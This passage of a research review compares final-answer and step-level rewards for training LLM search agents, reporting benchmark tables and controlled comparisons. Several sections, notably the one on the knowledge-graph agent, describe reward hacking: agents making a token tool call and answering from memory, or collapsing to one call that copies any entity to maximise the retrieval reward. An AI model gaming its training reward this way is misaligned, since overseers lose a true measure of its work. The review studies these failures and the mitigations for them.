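The methods differ in how much extra time and money they need. HiPRAG's tests took 13% of each training step's time, and calls to outside models added fees. CW-GRPO raised training time from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five, which is about 66% more GPU time. ReasonRAG has a one-time charge for GPT-4o, before training. SAAS needs no judge during training, but the model can't practise searching in half of its rollouts.

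### When the judge's preferences take over

HiPRAG gives its bonus only for correct answers, so its judges can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. In CW-GRPO, the judge can't change a rollout's reward. Both designs limit how much an agent can gain by satisfying the judge instead of answering the question.

But the judges' grades can still determine which correct rollouts training favors. Suppose five HiPRAG rollouts all answer correctly, but all the steps are good in one and only half are good in each of the others. Their rewards are 1.4 and 1.2, so GRPO gives the first an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5. An exact-match reward would have given all five an advantage of zero, so on questions the agent can already answer, the training signal comes entirely from the judges' grades.

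The method's benefit depends on choosing the bonus weight, λ_p, well. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.5%. They suggest that the larger bonus favored short, cautious rollouts and made the agent less likely to add a step that might correct a mistake. At 0.2, accuracy was 59.6%, almost the same as with no bonus.

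## Controlled comparisons of final-answer and step rewards

Most of the evidence for step rewards comes from papers that propose a method and test it with their own data, corpus and baseline. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* made a fairer comparison by training competing methods under the same conditions. It compared the Search-R1 recipe, which rewards only the final answer, with three methods that assign finer credit (GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO). The Search-R1 recipe came first in three of five settings.

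### Four algorithms in five settings

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt all four methods in one codebase. They trained each method for one pass over the same 9,000 multi-hop questions, with eight rollouts per question, at most four search turns, and their repaired copy of Wikipedia as the corpus. The setups were close but not identical. They scored final answers by token F1 for IGPO and by exact match for Search-R1, and they adjusted the learning rate for each method to keep training from collapsing.

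They also varied the model and the format it uses to search. Besides Search-R1's tags, they tried the Hermes format, which puts the query inside a structured JSON call. Qwen's instruct models had already learned to write such calls. The table gives the average exact match percentage over 4,125 test questions, with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
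|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Hermes | 49.49 (1.72) | 47.23 (1.62) | 49.12 (2.99) | 44.63 (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, Hermes | 45.20 (2.09) | 44.58 (1.58) | 33.77 (2.72) | 41.81 (2.01) |
| Qwen3 8B, Search-R1 tags | 42.40 (2.13) | 45.44 (1.61) | 42.87 (1.92) | 44.87 (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, Search-R1 tags | 39.60 (2.11) | 41.21 (1.67) | 38.13 (2.01) | 41.26 (1.88) |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, Search-R1 tags | 45.52 (1.99) | 43.54 (1.61) | 29.70 (1.00) | 40.53 (1.74) |

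Search-R1 won three of the five settings, by 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points, and came last in the third setting. Search-R1 and GiGPO both averaged 44.4% over the five settings, compared with 42.6% for Tree-GRPO and 38.7% for IGPO. Finer credit assignment therefore seems to have brought no consistent gain, but these results don't establish that the final-answer reward was better.

IGPO's scores varied the most. It nearly matched the best score on Qwen3 8B, at 49.12%, but reached only 29.70% on the Qwen2.5 base model, where it searched exactly once per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model follows instructions too poorly for its probability of the reference answer to be a useful guide. This may be right, but it explains less convincingly why IGPO also did badly on the instruct version of the same model with the Hermes format.

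In some cases, the format affected scores more than the algorithm did. With Qwen3 8B, switching from Hermes calls to Search-R1 tags lowered the final-answer method's score by 7.1 points, while the best and worst algorithms using Hermes calls differed by 4.9 points.

Batch size also changed some of the rankings. Batch size is the number of questions whose rollouts the software collects before it updates the model, so with a large batch the model learns partly from rollouts that an older version of it wrote. On Qwen3 8B with the Hermes format, Search-R1 scored highest at all five batch sizes from 32 to 512, which is better evidence for it than its narrow win in the table. But on the Qwen2.5 instruct model with Search-R1 tags, raising the batch size from 32 to 64 increased Search-R1's score from 39.60% to 44.93% and moved it from third place to first, while Tree-GRPO fell from first to last.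 A lead of a point or two in a single setting is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### How training changed the queries

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the trained agents searched better by running the four Qwen3 8B agents on 2,000 questions not used for training. At each search step, they gave the untrained model the same history and asked it to write the next query. They then compared the two queries' results on recall of the annotated documents and overlap with documents from earlier steps.

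| Method | Exact match (%) | Searches | Recall, trained and untrained (%) | Overlap, trained and untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 63.98 | 2.00 | 37.23, 41.73 | 4.20, 7.87 |
| GiGPO | 63.50 | 1.67 | 49.58, 40.00 | 10.48, 7.64 |
| IGPO | 66.08 | 3.00 | 43.09, 43.62 | 40.15, 36.02 |
| Tree-GRPO | 59.50 | 2.05 | 39.76, 42.55 | 26.51, 8.66 |

Only training with GiGPO led the model to write queries with higher recall, but the GiGPO agent also searched the least. Zhao and colleagues attribute both results to GiGPO's discount, which favors searches that lead quickly to an answer, so the agent stops early. When the final answers are wrong, IGPO's rewards for individual searches dominate the update, which Zhao and colleagues think pushes the agent to keep searching. Tree-GRPO neither discounts nor directly rewards an extra search, so its search count falls in between. Search-R1 has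 no rule about how the agent reaches an answer, and its agent learned to look for documents it had not yet seen.

However, per-query recall can make a focused search look poor. If an agent splits the Einstein question into two precise queries and each finds one of the two gold documents, each query has a recall of 50%, even though together they find both. Search-R1's lower recall and overlap could be partly due to queries like these.

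The 40% figure also overstates how much IGPO's queries contribute to its redundancy. Given the same histories, the untrained model wrote queries with an overlap of 36%. By the third search, the agent had probably found most of the useful documents in the corpus, so almost any further query would return documents it had already seen. IGPO's main fault was that it kept searching. Tree-GRPO changed the queries far more, since its overlap was three times the untrained model's.

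It is uncertain whether IGPO's reward leads to long searches. IGPO averaged 1.00 searches on the base model and about 1.5 on Qwen3 8B at every batch size above 32. A reward that always encouraged more searching should not give such different counts.

### Longer search budgets

A limit of four turns might hide the benefit of step rewards, which should help most in long rollouts. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3 8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns. The table gives exact match for each model tested at its training limit, with the average number of searches in brackets.

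| Turn limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.49 (1.72) | 47.23 (1.62) | 49.12 (3.00) | 44.63 (2.07) |
| 8 | 44.29 (4.00) | 43.39 (1.42) | 45.18 (2.70) | 44.74 (2.01) |
| 16 | 37.87 (2.51) | 44.96 (1.55) | 42.21 (2.96) | 42.69 (1.69) |
| 32 | 43.25 (5.40) | 42.29 (1.41) | 44.89 (2.16) | 44.29 (2.54) |

Three methods lost four to six points between the shortest and the longest limit, while Tree-GRPO stayed about the same. Search-R1 led only at four turns. At each longer limit, at least one finer-credit method beat it, though the ranking of the methods changed each time. These results weaken any general claim that the final-answer reward is best, but they don't show that finer credit solves the problem of long searches.

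Search-R1 was the only method that learned to search much more when allowed more turns. Its agent came to depend on them, and after training with 32 turns, it scored 22.12% when tested with only four, presumably because it often ran out of turns before answering. No method gained more than about half a point from having more turns at test time than in training.

The experiment may not have tested long searches fairly. Zhao and colleagues list a maximum response length of 4,096 tokens and say they changed one setting at a time. If that length included the retrieved passages, it would have cut off many long rollouts regardless of the turn limit. The questions are also too easy to test long searches, because an agent can answer almost all of them within eight searches. The agents searched only a local copy of Wikipedia, because repeating about 100 training runs with web search would have cost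 too much.

### A matched comparison that step credit won

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, also compared rewards under fixed conditions, but found a clear benefit from step credit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model on 14,000 questions built from linked facts in Wikipedia. Each question therefore came with its sub-questions and the passages that answer them. The baseline was GRPO with the token F1 of the final answer, and the main alternative added a score for evidence:

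coverage = (sub-questions whose passages the agent has retrieved) / (all sub-questions)

A search earns credit only if it raises coverage above its previous maximum, so a repeated query earns nothing.

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using this credit. The first adds a quarter of the final coverage to the rollout's reward, and GRPO spreads the result over all the rollout's tokens. The second compares each search's credit with that of the search at the same position in the other rollouts, without changing the rollout's reward. Suppose every rollout on the Einstein question finds Einstein first, and only one then searches for Einstein's education. That rollout's second query gets positive credit and the other rollouts' second queries get negative credit, regardless of the rollouts' final answers.

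The comparison included two further signals. One only checks whether the answer's text has appeared in the search results. The other gives credit for a fact only once the agent has also found the facts it depends on. For example, a question asked for the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The first search found the monarch and a passage on the right dynasty, but nothing that identified the father. Plain coverage, which counts every fact found, was 2/3. The stricter signal gave 1/3 because the dynasty didn't count until the father was identified. The table shows average token F1 over seven benchmarks, in percent. The baseline scored 51.25.

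| Signal | Added to the whole rollout | Credited to individual searches |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer text retrieved | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat the baseline, and each signal worked better when the credit went to individual searches. The best version raised exact match from 39.22% to 42.63%. Its F1 rose by 4.8 points on multi-hop questions and 1.2 on single-hop ones, a pattern one would expect if it was improving the search.

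Huang and colleagues tested whether credit has to reach the right search by shuffling it among rollouts at the same search position. Coverage then scored 52.22, keeping about a third of its gain, while the answer-text signal fell to 50.39, below the baseline. This is good evidence that assigning credit to the right search matters, because the amount of credit was the same.

They also tested *ARBOR*'s argument that process rewards matter most when all the answers in a group score alike. The model scored 52.07 when coverage credit was given only in tied groups, and 54.02, almost the full gain, when it was given only in the other groups. Breaking ties was therefore not the main benefit here, although tied groups also supplied less credit because they were a minority (332 of 768 in an early sample).

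The trained agent found more evidence without searching much more. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.51% to 31.97%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. At a given level of coverage, the two agents answered about equally well, so the gain seems to come from finding more evidence rather than using it better. Even so, the trained agent found all the evidence for only 167 questions, up from 142.

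Huang and colleagues tested one model and report one score per condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Step rewards also have an advantage in such comparisons because their weight is an extra setting to tune. In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), a step reward based on the model's uncertainty raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 61.2% to 65.9% at its best weight. The score was 63.8% at half that weight and 64.5% at double. Every weight improved the score, but the largest gain was nearly twice the smallest.

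### A reward ladder on a knowledge graph

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, tested a much less familiar kind of search. Their agent answers questions from Freebase, a database of linked facts, using four commands rather than queries in ordinary language. The commands list the relations leading into or out of an entity, or the entities at the other end of a relation. Entities have codes such as m.0d3k14, and a failed call returns an empty list with no explanation. To find where Einstein studied, the agent would need Einstein's code and the exact name of the education relation.

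Sun and Kazakov first trained Qwen2.5 7B instruct on 5,000 examples of correct command sequences, but it still scored about 0.1% exact match. They then trained it by GRPO with a series of rewards, each meant to fix a fault in the one before. Besides exact match, they measured the correct-via-tool rate, the share of questions where the answer is exactly correct and contains an entity returned by the tool. The table gives results on 3,531 test questions.

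| Training | Exact match (%) | Correct via tool (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Answer, valid calls, correct relations, matching reasoning | 32.5 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Answer, variety of commands, non-empty results (step 100) | 32.2 | 3.03 | 2.30 |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 38.4 | 3.77 | 3.00 |
| Answer, variety of commands, use of retrieved entities (step 250) | 39.5 | 9.57 | 3.00 |
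| The same, at step 300 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Self-distillation | 40.0 | 5.81 | 3.00 |

The model trained with the final-answer reward scored 0% because it stopped following the output format, and none of its 3,531 outputs was valid. A second run with Search-R1's published settings also produced no valid outputs, but 36.45% of them contained the correct answer. The model could still answer many questions, so the 0% score is a poor measure of what it knew or how well it could search. Neither run included a format reward, which might have prevented the problem.

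The first set of step rewards restored the format and brought exact match to 32.5%, but the agent had learned to make a call that satisfied the reward and then answer from memory. It made one call per question and always used the same command, the only one that never returns an empty list. Only one of the 3,531 questions had a correct answer that used a retrieved entity. When Sun and Kazakov gave the agent 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, it solved no more of them with the tool than without.

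Rewarding non-empty results and a variety of commands got the agent to use the tool, but only briefly. By step 150 it was writing search tags inside its reasoning, by step 200 the software could no longer parse its calls, and by step 250 exact match was near zero. With a KL penalty five times as strong, the model stayed closer to its starting point and training remained stable beyond step 400.

### How the agent gamed the retrieval reward

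The next reward gave a quarter of its weight to

(calls that returned an entity used in the answer) / (all calls)

It does not compare the entity with the reference answer, so a wrong entity counts as much as the right one. When training started from the stable agent, the correct-via-tool rate rose steadily from 3.77% to 9.57% over 250 steps, and the agent made about three calls per question throughout.

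Exact match rose by only about one point over the same period. By Sun and Kazakov's counts, correct answers that used a retrieved entity rose by 205, from 133 to 338, but those that used none fell by 164, which offset most of the gain. The agent therefore mostly changed how it reached correct answers, which may still be worthwhile on questions where its memory is unreliable.

Then, within 50 steps, calls fell from three to one and exact match fell from 39.5% to 0. The same collapse occurred with all four random seeds, without any change to the training settings. Sun and Kazakov hypothesize that the agent found a shortcut. An agent that makes three calls and takes its answer from the last one scores 1/3 on the retrieval part of the reward, while one that makes a single call, copies any entity from the result and stops scores 1. The total reward was highest just after the collapse, when almost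 no answers were correct.

An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers withheld the retrieval part of the reward until the agent had made two different calls with non-empty results. All three runs passed the usual collapse point and remained stable until they ended at steps 300, 350 and 400. Replacing empty results with informative error messages did not help, and both runs collapsed by step 150. This counts against Sun and Kazakov's broader argument that uninformative failures are a key reason training goes wrong on this tool, although the added messages also gave the agent more text to copy.

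The shortcut is probably not the only cause of the failure. At step 300 the retrieval part of the reward averaged about 0.51, which suggests that only about half of the answers copied a retrieved entity. By step 400 it had fallen to about 0.09, so the agent did not keep earning this reward consistently. At step 300, 12.1% of outputs still contained the correct answer although exact match was zero, which suggests that the output format had also broken down.

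DeSA's recall reward had a similar weakness, since exact match fell while recall kept rising. Some designs try to prevent this by tying step rewards to the final answer. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies its bonus for search calls by the answer's reward, so wrong answers get no bonus, and caps the bonus at 30 calls. *OASES* (2026) rewards each search for how much it improves the agent's ability to answer, measured by the same function that scores the final answer.

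Wang and colleagues, who proposed IGPO, say its reward is not subject to hacking, because training on information gain alone did not collapse. Information gain is harder to fake than the use of a retrieved entity because it depends on a reference answer the agent cannot see. But the knowledge-graph agent also improved for 250 steps before it collapsed, so one stable training run is limited evidence.

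### Learning from its own successes

Sun and Kazakov's remedy was self-distillation. They ran the stable agent on all 27,639 training questions, kept 14,082 rollouts with a correct answer, a productive tool call and a valid format, and trained the model to imitate them. They then continued with GRPO, using the earlier reward for varied commands and non-empty results.

The result was 40.0% exact match, with an average of 40.2% over four seeds. Starting from the original instruct model, without the 5,000 hand-built examples, worked equally well. The gain in accuracy is small, since the stable agent had already reached 38.4% and further GRPO training without the imitation stage brought it to 39.4%. The main benefit of self-distillation was reaching this level without collapsing.

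Sun and Kazakov define a productive call as one that returned an entity used in the answer, so the filter they describe for selecting rollouts is at least as strict as the criterion for the correct-via-tool rate. Yet the filter kept 51% of the training rollouts, while the same agent's correct-via-tool rate on test questions was 3.77%. Either the filter was looser than they describe or the agent did far better on questions it had already seen.

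The correct-via-tool rate probably understates how much the final agent gained from the tool. In a test on 200 questions, the agent answered 38.4% correctly with the tool and 26.4% without it, a gap of 12 points, while its correct-via-tool rate was only 5.81%. A call can help the agent choose between candidate answers without returning the exact words of the answer. Removing the tool may also have lowered the accuracy of a model trained with it, so the true benefit could lie between 5.81 and 12 points.

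### Why the studies reach different results

"Step reward" means different things in these studies. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO take the score of the final answer and divide the credit differently. Huang and colleagues add a record of which passages the agent needed and credit the search that found them. Sun and Kazakov mostly reward the form of the calls and combine all the rewards into one score per rollout, which GRPO spreads over all the tokens. Their experiment shows that an agent can exploit a badly chosen reward for tool use, but it doesn't test credit for individual searches. Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes no method that rewards annotated evidence.

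The models also differed greatly in how often they succeeded before training, which matters because a final-answer reward gives little help to an agent that almost never succeeds. In most of Zhao and colleagues' settings, the model could already write a readable query and get useful text back, so some rollouts succeeded and the reward could reinforce them. The knowledge-graph model began with almost no exactly correct answers. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model without special training, gave outputs containing the correct answer on only 6.2% of 500 questions with the same four commands. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried the Hermes format on a base model that could not reliably write JSON, and training failed completely.

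Which failure appears can also depend on the model. When Sun and Kazakov applied self-distillation to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of rollouts that used the tool fell from 44.4% after the imitation stage to 0.1% after 50 steps of GRPO. Exact match rose from 28.4% to 32.7% over the same steps, and later to 34.5%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that the agent had almost stopped searching.

The IGPO results are the hardest to reconcile, because both teams used Qwen2.5 7B instruct. In the original paper, IGPO beat GRPO by 8.3 points of token F1. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it trailed the final-answer method by 11.4 points of exact match with one format and 1.5 with the other. The original experiments used live Google results instead of a local corpus, up to ten turns instead of four, and 16 rollouts per question instead of eight. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has varied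 them one at a time. The original gain over GRPO is still credible under the original conditions, because Wang and colleagues trained both methods with the same settings. Their comparison with other search agents is weaker, because they copied those agents' scores from other papers.

A weak baseline can make a step reward look better than it is. Xu and colleagues raised the score of their Search-R1 reproduction from 40.3% to 44.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 28.9% to 33.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one, by combining their simpler prompt and penalised token-F1 reward with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. They gave no credit for individual searches. PiCA's gain over PPO at the larger size was 4.6 points, and DeSA's gain over an exact-match reward was 2.2. Better tuning of the ordinary recipe can therefore produce gains as large as those from many step rewards.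 A tuned baseline might still benefit from credit for individual searches, so the two gains don't necessarily overlap.

Harder questions might separate the methods more clearly, since credit for individual steps should matter most on questions that can take dozens of searches, like those in BrowseComp. Another paper titled *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which proposes a method called SSPO, points out that several earlier step-reward papers did not test on such questions. KnowGPO beat GRPO on them, though perhaps partly by chance.
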